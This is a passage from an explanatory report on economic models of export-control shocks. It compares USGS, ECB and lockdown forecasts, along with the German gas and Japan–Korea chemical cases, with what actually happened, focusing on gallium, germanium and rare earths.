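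An analyst can turn a supply cut into a fall in demand, which is then supposed to explain the fall in output. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues call this circular in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), a US Geological Survey study. Oosterhaven finds in *Negative IO Supply Shock Analyses* (2022) that a popular variant of the input-output model also ignores substitution, so it misses the gains of firms that supply replacements for the missing goods. Limiting supply and demand at the same time is not enough to fix the problem. In *Modeling simultaneous supply and demand shocks in input-output networks* (2021), existing models with both limits produced infeasible results for the pandemic lockdowns in Germany, Italy and Spain.

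### The Geological Survey's model

Nassar and colleagues built their model to estimate what the United States would lose if China withheld gallium or germanium for up to a year. The model still uses the input-output table but starts from the mineral's supply.

The first calculation covers the mineral market outside China. Any stocks that governments and companies can release come off the cut. For germanium, Nassar and colleagues estimated that stocks alone could offset the loss of up to 58% of China's net exports. A price rise then closes the rest of the gap, partly by drawing out more production elsewhere and partly by making buyers use less:

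remaining cut ÷ initial consumption = (P′ ÷ P)^(supply elasticity) − (P′ ÷ P)^(demand elasticity)

P is the old price and P′ the new one. The supply elasticity is roughly the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage change in purchases for the same price rise. For gallium, the estimates were 0.40 for supply and −0.53 for demand. If the remaining cut equals half of what the world outside China consumes, the equation balances when the price rises by about 74%, because 1.74^0.40 − 1.74^(−0.53) ≈ 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50. Other producers make up half of the missing supply, and a 25% fall in consumption accounts for the other half.

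That result depends on producers having enough spare capacity. If it is only 10% of initial consumption, the shortage is 50 − 10 = 40%, and the price has to rise to about 2.6 times its old level before buyers cut back that far. Nassar and colleagues assume that US supply falls by the same percentage as supply in the rest of the world outside China.

The second step limits how much of the mineral American industries can use. The model multiplies each industry's mineral use per dollar of output by that industry's new output. The total across all industries must not exceed the amount available.

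Applied crudely, the limit would exaggerate the damage. Suppose chipmaking is the only industry that uses a mineral, has an output of $100 billion and can get 40% less of the mineral than before. With a fixed amount of mineral per dollar of output, the whole industry would have to shrink by 40%, or $40 billion. But most chips may not contain the mineral at all. Nassar and colleagues therefore add a threshold, the share of an industry's output that uses the mineral, and assume that those products are the first to go. If the share is 10%, output has to fall by only

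0.40 × 0.10 = 4%, or $4 billion.

The threshold makes a tenfold difference here, and it is often a rough estimate from census data or market research. Nassar and colleagues also have to assume that the affected products go to the same mix of customers as the rest of the industry's output. If most of the chips that need gallium went into radar sets, the model would spread the loss over phones, cars and computers instead.

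Many combinations of industry outputs can satisfy the mineral limit, just as two different falls in demand satisfied the metal limit in the invented economy. Nassar and colleagues choose the combination that disturbs the old pattern of trade least, by minimising

Σ(change in each sale between industries)² + Σ(change in each industry's final sales)² + Σ(change in each industry's value added)²

Value added is an industry's contribution to GDP, its output minus the inputs it buys from other industries. In the invented economy, this sum is 127 if final buyers of metal take the whole loss and 775 if final buyers of machinery do. It is lowest, at just under 127, when final sales of metal fall by $7.9 million and final sales of machinery fall by $0.4 million. The rule therefore gives a result very close to the one in which final buyers of metal take the whole loss.

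The rule assumes that companies, households and governments will try to return to their old habits as soon as they can. That is plausible for the first year, but the way a metal is actually rationed need not minimise a sum of squares. Suppliers may sell to the highest bidder, or a government may put weapons makers first. The rule also measures losses in dollars, not percentages, so a $50 million loss counts the same whether it wipes out a small industry or barely affects a large one.

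Further conditions keep each industry within its production capacity and GDP within an official estimate of the economy's potential. The extra cost of the mineral is subtracted from the profits of the industries that buy it directly. For a complete cut-off, almost all of the estimated GDP loss came from products that companies could no longer make. Higher prices accounted for 6% of the loss from gallium and 2% of the loss from germanium.

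The model counts only the mineral's use in American industries, so it leaves out the indirect losses through foreign suppliers that Combs described. It also assumes that each industry uses a fixed mix of inputs, which tends to overstate losses. For example, a phone company in the model can't replace a fibre-optic link with a wireless one, even if it could in reality.

The Geological Survey has since extended the method to 84 mineral commodities. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, replaced the threshold by splitting each affected industry into a part that uses the mineral and a part that doesn't. They also used newer data and a slightly different scenario, in which the United States loses its net imports from China and other countries are not allowed to pass on Chinese material. The estimated loss fell from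 $3.1 billion to $1.4 billion for a gallium cut-off and rose from $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion for germanium. Because the results changed so much between two versions from largely the same team, there is good reason to treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### How rigid is production?

In a Leontief recipe, no input can replace another, so losing half of any input halves output. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, point out that if this rule is applied literally, closing restaurants would stop steel mills, because steel companies buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and client dinners.

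Pichler and colleagues modelled the British lockdown of 2020. They asked analysts which inputs each of 55 industries could do without for two months, and let production in the model continue without those inputs. In May 2020, they forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The official estimate turned out to be 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions was a 16.6% fall, and the Bank of England forecast 30%.

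This is one of the best real forecasts an input-output model has produced, but Pichler and colleagues interpreted it cautiously. When they reviewed it, they found that several combinations of assumptions could produce an accurate total. Severe initial shocks with a rigid production recipe made the economy collapse almost completely, and mild shocks with a flexible recipe produced too small a recession, but errors in the two assumptions can offset each other and leave the total about right. For individual industries, the forecast missed by about 14 percentage points on average, and even the improved version did badly on vehicle manufacturing, the industry mentioned most often in warnings about mineral controls.

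Economists describe the ground between a fixed recipe and free replacement with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily producers can replace one input with others. At zero, they can't replace it at all. Aguilar and colleagues, in the European Central Bank study of rare earths, use a standard formula built around this number:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × R^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

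Y is output, R is the quantity of rare earths, X is all other inputs and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Rare earths' share of total costs, α (alpha), is 0.0003, or three cents in every $100.

Now halve the rare earths and leave everything else alone. The formula simplifies to

new output ÷ old output = [1 − α + α × 2^((1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.1, the power of 2 is 2⁹ = 512. The bracket is then 0.9997 + 0.0003 × 512 = 1.153, and raising it to the power −1/9 gives 0.984, so output falls by 1.6%. With an elasticity of 0.2, the power of 2 is only 2⁴ = 16, and output falls by 0.1%. With an elasticity of 0.05, it is 2¹⁹, more than half a million, and output falls by 23%.

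The size of the cut has a similar effect:

| Elasticity | 40% less rare earth | 50% less | 60% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 23% | 39% |

These output losses illustrate the formula, and the largest could not actually happen. The formula treats the whole economy as one factory, so it implies that a shortage of magnets would also stop work at hair salons and law firms. If the 4 to 7% of US output that relies on rare earths fell by half, the direct loss would be at most 3.5% of total output.

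The table still shows why two competent economists can disagree by a factor of a hundred about the effects of the same shortage. Elasticities of 0.05 and 0.2 both mean "very hard to replace" in ordinary language. To tell them apart, economists would need to observe how factories cope with a severe shortage, and such shortages have been rare and brief.

The table also shows that a common shortcut can understate the loss from a large shock. Under Hulten's theorem (1978), the loss from a small shock to one industry is about the size of the shock times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For rare earths, this gives 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.015%, a hundredth of the table's loss at an elasticity of 0.1. The theorem holds for small shocks, when buyers can still adjust. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended it to large ones by adding elasticities of substitution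 and the links between industries. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, this almost tripled the estimated effect on world output.

### The European Central Bank study

Aguilar and colleagues assume that China withholds part of its rare earth exports for 18 months, which is long enough to empty Western stocks but too short for buyers to switch permanently to other materials. They base the size of the cut on the fall in Chinese exports in April and May 2025. They also reduce supply from other countries, because China dominates refining and had claimed control over foreign goods containing its rare earths. They then run this scenario through three models.

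The simplest method is the formula above. With a baseline elasticity of 0.10 and a cost share of 0.0003, it gives a US output loss of around 0.6% when supply falls by about 44%, and more than double that loss when supply falls by 50%. Taiwan loses more than the United States because it makes many electronics, and Japan loses less because it has reduced its dependence on China since 2010. Economists used the same kind of formula in 2022 to estimate what Germany would lose without Russian gas.

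A second model adds prices, wages and a central bank, but covers only the United States. In the model, an industry that relies on rare earths makes up 7% of the economy, and rare earths are 1% of the materials it uses. To halve the industry's use of them, Aguilar and colleagues raise the effective price of rare earths by close to 500%. This raises the industry's materials costs by 5% and its total costs by about 2.5%. Overall inflation is 0.2 percentage points higher after a year, the central bank raises interest rates by about the same amount, and output growth falls by around 0.2 points. Some of that loss comes from parts of the economy that use no rare earths, because higher interest rates reduce spending everywhere.

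The figures in this model seem to come from a straight-line approximation. Multiplying 500% by the elasticity of 0.10 gives the 50% fall in use, and multiplying it by the 1% share gives the 5% rise in material costs. In the exact formula, the price of rare earths would have to rise about a thousandfold relative to the industry's other materials (2¹⁰ = 1,024) before companies halved their use of rare earths relative to those materials. Straight-line versions are common in models of this type and work well for small changes, but for a severe shortage they leave out the steep rise in losses that makes a low elasticity dangerous.

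The largest of the three models links 44 industries in the United States, the euro area, China and the rest of the world. Aguilar and colleagues represent the controls as higher costs of shipping rare earths out of China, and add a fall in demand to mimic rationing further along the supply chain. In one version, producers can hardly replace rare earths with other inputs. In another, they also struggle to switch to non-Chinese suppliers. Car and electrical equipment makers lose the most, while services lose little. China's GDP rises at first, because scarcity lets it charge more and draws production towards it, but foreign customers, now poorer, then buy fewer Chinese goods of every kind. Because the model groups Japan, South Korea and Taiwan into "the rest of the world", it can't separately show the effects on the places where a shortage of magnets or chips would hurt most.

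Across the three models, US output falls by 0.3 to 0.6%. If the ban is near-total and substitution is almost impossible, the loss is about 1.7% in the 44-industry model and 2.3 to 3.2% with the simple formula.

The models' agreement on the main scenario is weaker support than it appears, because all three use the same scenario and similarly low elasticities. The American and European estimates are also not fully independent, since the 0.10 elasticity comes from research led by Ensieh Shojaeddini, who also worked on the Geological Survey's model. That research measured how much buyers cut their purchases when prices rise. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the elasticity of substitution, but use it because they lack equally detailed direct evidence. The right value also changes over time, since a carmaker that can do nothing about missing magnets in the first month may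 have a motor without rare earths two years later.

### What industry averages hide

Input-output tables treat each industry as a single company. Diem, Borsos and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023), using records of almost every supply relationship in Hungary, 1.1 million links between 243,399 companies.

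Economists begin with a small invented economy in which a group of suppliers loses a quarter of its output and the manufacturers that buy from them lose a quarter of theirs. An industry table spreads the loss among the manufacturers' customers, so industry 1 shrinks by 12.5% and industry 5 by 16.7%. But if there are only two manufacturers, one selling only to industry 1 and the other only to industry 5, the table gives these same wrong estimates whichever manufacturer's supplier fails. If the first manufacturer's supplier fails, industry 1 loses 25% and industry 5 loses nothing. If the second manufacturer's supplier fails, industry 5 loses 33% and industry 1 loses nothing.

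Real companies differ about as much as the ones in the example. On average, two Hungarian firms in the same industry had less than a quarter of their purchases in common, measured by the industries they bought from.

Diem and colleagues then simulated the pandemic shock of early 2020, using each company's actual job losses. They estimated a loss of 9.6% of national output with the industry table and 11.5% with the company network. They also ran 1,000 variations that kept each industry's total initial shock the same but changed which of its companies were hit. The industry-table estimate was 9.6% every time, while the company-network estimates ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%. Losses were largest when the shock happened to hit companies that many others depended on.

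The errors were larger for single industries. The industry table understated the losses of computer and electronics makers by about 60% and overstated those of oil refiners by 87%. A forecast that is roughly right about GDP can therefore be badly wrong about individual industries' losses, which are often what a company or ministry most wants to know.

Fixed input requirements cause much of the error in the national total. When Diem and colleagues let all companies replace inputs freely, the range of national losses narrowed to between 9.5 and 10.8%. Which supplier fails matters less if its customers can use substitutes. For a mineral with an elasticity of substitution near zero, the problems of replacement and averaging make each other worse.

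These are comparisons between two simulations, and nobody can directly observe how much output Hungary lost through supply links alone. The data also omit imports and exports, which is a serious gap for studying export controls because the shortage would arrive through importing companies. Few countries have data like these, and analysts outside China are unlikely to have them for Chinese suppliers.

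### Retaliation as an input

All these models assume that the target has already retaliated. Aguilar and colleagues state that they take China's controls as given rather than predicting them. They choose their scenario based on China's reluctance to drive customers away, but they don't estimate how likely that scenario is.

In 2025, Nassar and colleagues multiplied the estimated loss from each of more than 1,200 possible trade disruptions by the probability that it would happen. A halt in South African exports of rhodium, a metal used in catalytic converters, would cost the United States an estimated $64 billion, but at a probability of about 4% it counts as $2.5 billion. A halt in Chinese exports of samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, would cost an estimated $4.5 billion and counts in full because its probability is 100%. Samarium therefore ranks first, but it would fall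 below rhodium if its probability were 50%.

The 100% figure is hard to defend as a forecast. Nassar and colleagues assigned it to 17 minerals that China had already banned or restricted, and so treated licensing rules as a complete cut-off lasting a year. They reissued the report with updated references in April 2026 and kept gallium, germanium and antimony at 100%, although China had suspended its ban on selling them to the United States five months earlier.

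For most other cases, the probabilities come from machine learning models trained on data such as a country's past trade barriers and its dominance of the export market. These probabilities are estimates for an ordinary year and do not change when Washington announces new chip controls. To estimate the cost of such controls, a forecaster would have to use the probability of retaliation after they are announced instead, such as the roughly 50% chance of a new mineral control within a month of a major US measure.

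The forecaster also needs a range of possible cuts, because a single best guess can badly understate the expected damage. Suppose a 40% cut and a 60% cut are equally likely. At an elasticity of 0.1, the simple formula gives a loss of 1.6% for the average cut of 50%. But it gives a loss of 0.3% for the 40% cut and 8% for the 60% cut, an average of about 4%.

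## How did forecasts of other supply cut-offs and sanctions fare?

Events in Germany in 2022 tested the simple formula that European Central Bank economists later applied to rare earths. Forecasters made public predictions about the German case, the 2022 sanctions on Russia and Japan's 2019 controls on chipmaking chemicals before the outcomes were known.

### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas. On 7 March, a group of economists published an estimate, written in ten days, that an immediate stop to Russian gas would leave German output in the first year 1 to 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Two of them later reviewed the forecast with a colleague in *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023).

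One of their calculations needs only the fall in gas imports and the share of national spending that goes on gas, before and after:

loss ≈ old share × log change in imports + ½ × change in share × log change in imports

Suppose imports fall by 30%, so that the log change is log(0.7) ≈ −0.36, and scarcity drives the gas bill from 1.2% of national spending to 4.8%. Then

1.2% × (−0.36) + ½ × 3.6% × (−0.36) ≈ −1%.

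The first term is Hulten's rule for small shocks. The second captures bottlenecks, because the price of an input that buyers can't replace will soar and push up its share of spending. With this formula, we can judge how large the gas bill could get, which is easier than arguing about elasticities. A 30% cut would cause a 12% loss only if gas absorbed roughly two-thirds of all national spending, which is absurd even though the approximation is crude for such a large change.

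The highest loss in the group's detailed model was 2.3%. They rounded it up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out, chiefly that households with large gas bills would spend less on everything else.

Others expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted "to destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that he said did not work. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. Germany's central bank, without such funding, estimated 5.1%. Many of the warnings assumed that a lack of gas would stop glassmaking, then bottling, then the supply of medicines. The government decided to keep buying Russian gas.

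Instead, Russia cut flows through the main pipeline to 40% in June and about 20% in July, then stopped them on 31 August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries, led by Norway, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Consumption fell by 20%, which covered the rest and left enough gas to build up storage.

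In early August, before the complete stop, the economists had also published a path for cutting consumption. It can be checked line by line:

| Gas users | Expected cut | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | 20% |

The forecast for power stations was far off because gas plants had to keep running after faults at French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower left Europe short of electricity.

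German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by close to 20%, while other industrial production declined only slightly. Making ammonia takes a lot of gas, so BASF made much less of it at its main German site and imported it from plants in the United States and elsewhere. Its customers still got their ammonia, so the losses didn't spread further down the supply chain.

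This evidence rules out the worst forecasts, because with growth near zero, a 12% loss would mean that the German economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%. It doesn't prove that the loss was between 1 and 3%, since nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas.

The March forecast also concerned an immediate stop, but Germany kept receiving Russian gas for several more months. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) from Russia between April and August and ended the winter with about 160 TWh in storage. Without the Russian gas, it would still have had 60 TWh, a quarter of its storage capacity. The calculation shows that Germany would not have run out of gas. Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier stop would probably have raised prices and costs, but the calculation does not estimate how much more Germany would have paid.

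### Luck, policy and the neighbours

Moll and colleagues compared 2022 with the long-term warming trend and found that milder weather explained only 18 TWh of a 142 TWh fall in Germany's gas use. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on the paper, agreed that the mild winter, a popular explanation, did not account for Germany's escape. Germany also had bad luck, including the French reactor faults and a fire that closed a large American gas export plant for months.

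Hamilton gave more weight to Germany's neighbours. Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but it had been passing much of its gas on to other countries. It cut those exports, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Zachmann said in the discussion that Germany would have suffered greatly on its own. Europe also drew in liquefied gas by outbidding other buyers at extremely high prices. A forecast could therefore get Germany's losses right and still miss much of the harm, because part of it fell on other countries.

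Hamilton also objected that the simple formula reduces gas while keeping every worker and machine fully employed, which comes close to ruling out a recession by assumption. The March paper had relied on government spending and interest rate policy to prevent a recession, and high inflation made further stimulus impossible. Moll and colleagues concede that this was probably the largest gap in their analysis, but they point to two later studies that included the missing effects. One estimated a loss below 3%, and the other a loss of up to 3.4%.

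Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, stressed that such forecasts assume that policy leaves price signals intact. Germany's relief scheme did so. Take a household that used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and now faces a price of 25 cents. The state credited it with the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of its past use:

8,000 × €0.13 = €1,040.

The credit did not depend on current use, so each kilowatt-hour saved still cut the bill by 25 cents. Under a simple price cap of 12 cents, the saving would have been only 12 cents. Schularick agreed that the response had depended on effective price signals. The forecast's accuracy therefore depended partly on sensible policy, and the forecast might have looked much too optimistic under a blanket price cap.

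### Russia under sanctions

Official forecasters made a larger error about Russia. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* forecast that Russian GDP would fall by 8.5% that year and 2.3% the next. The World Bank expected a fall of 11.2% in 2022, and Russia's own central bank expected 8 to 10%. Output fell by 1 to 2% in 2022, then grew by around 4% in both 2023 and 2024 before slowing sharply in 2025.

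Over the two years combined, the Fund's forecast implied that output in 2023 would be about 11% below its 2021 level (0.915 × 0.977 ≈ 0.89). Output in 2023 was instead 2 to 3% above that level.

The forecasters had expected more damage to Russia's exports and banks. By July 2022 the Fund had raised its forecast for the year to −6%, because oil and other exports were holding up and the authorities had contained the financial shock. Western governments had also largely avoided restricting Russia's main source of income. The EU's embargo on Russian crude oil began only in December 2022, and its sanctions had still not covered gas by late 2023. Russia had record export revenues in 2022. Moll and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier oil embargo and price cap could have cut its oil earnings by up to $50 billion, or about a third. They also note that Russian companies found substitutes, as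 German companies did.

These forecasts are a poor test of export controls. They covered frozen reserves, departing foreign companies and technology restrictions together, and Russia obtained many restricted goods through third countries. GDP also reflects little of what the controls were meant to achieve. It rises when a factory makes more artillery shells, even if households are no better off and the factory's machine tools are getting worse.

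### Japan's controls on chipmaking chemicals

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresists, which are light-sensitive coatings used to print circuit patterns; and fluorinated polyimides, which go into flexible displays. Japan cited lapses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, but many observers saw the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

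The potential losses were far larger than the value of the chemicals. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), staff of the US International Trade Commission, calculated in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* that each month South Korea bought $33.6 million of these chemicals from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts. They gave $8.4 billion as an upper bound on monthly losses if production stopped completely.

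Economists in South Korea mostly forecast what would follow from a shortage of a given size:

- Chang Jae-chul of KB Securities, quoted by Lee (2019), in *Japan's export control to further strain Korean economy*, estimated that a 10% drop in chip exports could take 0.6 percentage points off growth. Chips made up about 6% of GDP, and a tenth of 6% is 0.6%.
- Cho Gyeong-lyeob of the Korea Economic Research Institute assumed a 30% drop in chip-related supplies. In *Japan's export restrictions expected to cut two countries' GDP*, Cho put the loss at about 2.2% of GDP, rising to at least 3% if South Korea retaliated.
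- A state-run institute looked at the controls Japan had actually imposed and forecast a loss of 0.27 to 0.44 points, according to The Phnom Penh Post.

A month after Japan's export controls on South Korea began, *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling* (The Japan News, 2019) reported no noticeable effect on production in either country. Japan approved some shipments in August. In December it began offering three-year bulk licences for photoresists, though *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) noted that the other two chemicals remained restricted.

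The best later evidence comes from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), which compares trade in the three chemicals with trade in similar products and with Japan's sales to other countries. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the first three months. Exports of the other two chemicals showed no clear fall, largely because the controls covered only a small part of each customs category. South Korean chip exports dipped in late 2019, but world demand for memory chips was also falling, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence of an effect "not conclusive".

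The 30% supply cut therefore never happened, and Cho's forecast remains untested. South Korea's economy grew by about 2% in 2019, close to the 1.8% that Morgan Stanley had forecast in July, according to Kim (2019). But the bank had cited the dispute as only one of several factors.

The near-total loss of Japanese hydrogen fluoride is more informative, because chipmaking continued without it. South Korean companies bought more from Taiwan and the United States, and ETNews reported that Chinese suppliers also replaced Japanese ones. Domestic producers moved faster than expected. In August 2019, a Citigroup analyst thought Japanese suppliers' decades of experience were "just too big for new players" (Taipei Times, 2019), but by January 2020 the local company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of very high purity, according to the South Korean government.

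South Korean buyers got around the control on the most advanced photoresists by buying from a Japanese company's factory in Belgium. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold, and Samsung reportedly bought from a joint venture there between Japan's JSR and a Belgian research institute. The control applied to shipments from Japan, so JSR could still supply Samsung from Belgium.

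Goodman and colleagues correctly predicted that, in the longer term, even minimal delays would push South Korean chipmakers to find other suppliers at Japan's expense. Makioka and Zhang found that investment by four South Korean chemical producers roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020, while sales at four Japanese competitors fell three years running. Few had foreseen the effect on other trade. South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands almost vanished for one quarter, perhaps because chipmakers postponed deliveries until they were sure of their chemical supply. That explanation is tentative, because a few very expensive machines can greatly change such figures.

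### Why the warnings ran high

The most alarming forecasts overstated the damage to Germany and Russia, and the severe shortage feared in South Korea did not happen. Germany lost its Russian gas but adapted better than the pessimists expected. Russia kept most of its export income. In South Korea's case, Japanese officials granted export licences and suppliers shipped from other countries. A more accurate elasticity of substitution would have improved only the German forecasts, because the errors in the other two cases came from mispredicting what governments would do.

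Three cases are too few to justify discounting every warning, especially as people tend to remember the most extreme forecasts. Goodman and colleagues describe a counterexample from 2011, when an earthquake crippled Renesas, a Japanese maker of automotive chips, and disrupted vehicle production at Toyota, Nissan and Honda for several months.

Some of those who gave high estimates stood to gain from them. BASF relied heavily on cheap Russian gas, and unions feared for jobs. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, which told reporters that new photoresists take up to two years to develop, was the leading seller of the existing ones. But Russia's central bank had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage from sanctions, and its forecast was about as wrong as the Fund's. Optimists can have interests too, since Moll and Schularick were evaluating their own forecast and wanted tougher sanctions.

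Hassan suggests checking public warnings against what executives tell investors. In German companies' calls with investors, gas supply peaked at about 2% of all mentions of risk, well behind inflation. Four weeks after Brudermüller's warning, BASF's managers told investors that they could halve gas use without stopping production. Executives also have reasons to reassure investors, so the truth may lie between the two accounts.

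### From gas to specialised parts

Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas because it burns the same way and any customer can use it once it is in the pipeline network. Photoresist is harder to replace because makers adjust it to a particular customer and process. Goodman and colleagues report that choosing a photoresist takes several months, and that a factory that changes supplier has to start testing from scratch, even if the formula is nominally the same. Stocks offer limited protection because the chemicals keep for only three to six months. Hydrogen fluoride is harder to replace than gas but easier than photoresist, since many companies can make the basic acid but few can make it pure enough for advanced chips.

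The German result depends on at least a little substitution. In the simple formula, a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 2.7% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.05, but by the full 20% if it is zero. A car factory waiting for one approved chip may have an elasticity very close to zero for several months.

A whole economy has more options than a single factory. Buyers can choose a different model or import a finished car, just as German companies imported ammonia. Moll and colleagues argue that industry leaders who saw no substitute for gas were often right about their own machines but wrong to think the same applied to the whole country. By the same reasoning, a shortage of specialised parts could stop particular factories for a long time while reducing GDP only slightly. But participants in the discussion of their paper also raised the post-pandemic chip shortage, which hit car and electronics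 production and added to inflation. None of them fully explained why it had done so much more damage than the loss of Russian gas.

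## How did forecasts of the mineral export bans compare with what happened?

Refined minerals are harder to replace than gas but easier to replace than photoresist. Gallium from Japan works as well as equally pure gallium from China, but far fewer countries can supply gallium than gas. China has repeatedly restricted exports of these minerals since 2010. Prices have risen steeply and some factories have stopped, but economists have found no large loss of national output.

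### Japan in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later Japanese companies began to report that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. At the time, Japan bought 80 to 90% of its rare earths from China. Japan released the captain on 25 September, and Chinese customs offices started clearing some cargoes within days, but delays continued into November, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*.

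China never announced an embargo, and researchers still dispute how complete the stoppage was. Sceptics point out that China had already cut its export quotas sharply in July, which could explain the scarcity without any attempt to punish Japan, and that trade statistics show no clear break in September. Wang and colleagues, analysts at an environmental think tank, reply that the statistics are too coarse to show one. If shipments stop for the last ten days of a month, the month's tonnage falls by a third, but a 50% price rise would leave the value of the month's trade unchanged. The statistics also combine valuable heavy rare earths with cheap ones such as cerium. As for the quotas, industry observers at the time did not expect exporters to use them up before late October.

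In a Japanese government survey that September, all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. This is good evidence that the disruption was widespread, but it doesn't show how much material China held back, because an obstacle could be anything from a slow inspection to a refusal.

On 28 September 2010 Japan's economy minister, Banri Kaieda, said that the de facto ban was having "profoundly great impacts" on the economy. Rare earth prices rose by over 80%, according to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, but Aguilar and colleagues report that later assessments found negligible effects on the economy as a whole. Japanese companies recycled rare earths, stopped putting them in less valuable goods and sped up the use of techniques they had already developed. The better-known inventions, a Hitachi motor without rare earths and an Aichi magnet without dysprosium, appeared only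 in 2012. The people affected thought the cut-off had no end date, and their alarm seems to have been mainly a mistake about how long it would last.

### What the Geological Survey forecast for gallium and germanium

The forecast for gallium and germanium contained many numbers to check, unlike the 2010 warnings. The US Geological Survey announced it on 19 November 2024 (USGS, 2024), two weeks before China banned sales of both metals to the United States. Nassar and colleagues estimated that US GDP would fall by $3.4 billion if China stopped all its net exports of both metals for a year. Changing the main assumptions gave a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion, which they warn is not a statistical confidence interval.

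In the forecast's intermediate steps, the amount of gallium available outside China would fall by 39.5% and its price would rise by over 150%. The amount of germanium available there would fall by only 5.5% and its price would rise by 26%, because other countries produced more of it and held larger stocks.

USGS specialists have since published figures for 2025 in *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) and *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Those figures are estimates, as are all the germanium import figures.

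| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gallium consumption (tonnes) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| US gallium metal imports (tonnes) | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| US gallium arsenide wafer imports (tonnes, gross weight) | 424 | 163 | 152 | 110 |
| Average price of US gallium metal imports ($/kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| US germanium metal imports (tonnes) | 14 | 22 | 21 | 7 |
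| US germanium dioxide imports (tonnes of germanium) | 15 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| European germanium metal price ($/kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

### Germanium: a small shortage that turned out large

The price of germanium more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. It more than tripled from its 2022 level, a rise about eight times the 26% forecast, even though China cut exports by less than the forecast assumed. The forecast was for a complete stop to exports, but China banned sales only to the United States. Its exports of germanium metal to all countries were 80% lower in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same months of 2023.

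The model's own equation suggests where the error came from. With no change in demand, the price depends on how much germanium is left and on the elasticity of demand, which Nassar and colleagues put at −0.245:

new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(−1/0.245)

With 5.5% less germanium, this gives 0.945^(−4.08) ≈ 1.26, the forecast rise of 26%. The price actually rose to 3.17 times its old level between 2022 and 2025, which would require the quantity to fall by about 25%. US net imports of germanium metal and dioxide fell from about 22 tonnes to 17 over those years, or 24%. Buyers seem to have reacted to scarcity much as the model assumed, but supply fell by several times as much as it predicted.

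The close match is partly luck. The United States is only one of the buyers outside China, and germanium prices also rose substantially inside China, which a limit on exports can't easily explain. But the forecast probably overestimated supply. It assumed that stocks could replace up to 58% of China's exports, but stocks relieve a shortage only if their owners sell. At first, American buyers instead increased their imports of germanium metal, by 57% from 2022 to 2023. Supply outside China also shrank when a mine in Tennessee, whose zinc ore contains germanium, suspended operations in November 2023.

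### Gallium: steady consumption, with a gap in the data

The gallium price forecast was either very accurate or much too high, depending on which price is used to check it. CSIS reports that gallium in Rotterdam reached $687 a kilogram in May 2025, over 150% above its level before the controls. But the average price of American gallium imports in 2025 was only 34% higher than in 2022. Gallium prices differ by purity, by market and between wholesale and retail sales, so a price forecast can't be scored properly unless the forecaster specifies in advance which price it refers to.

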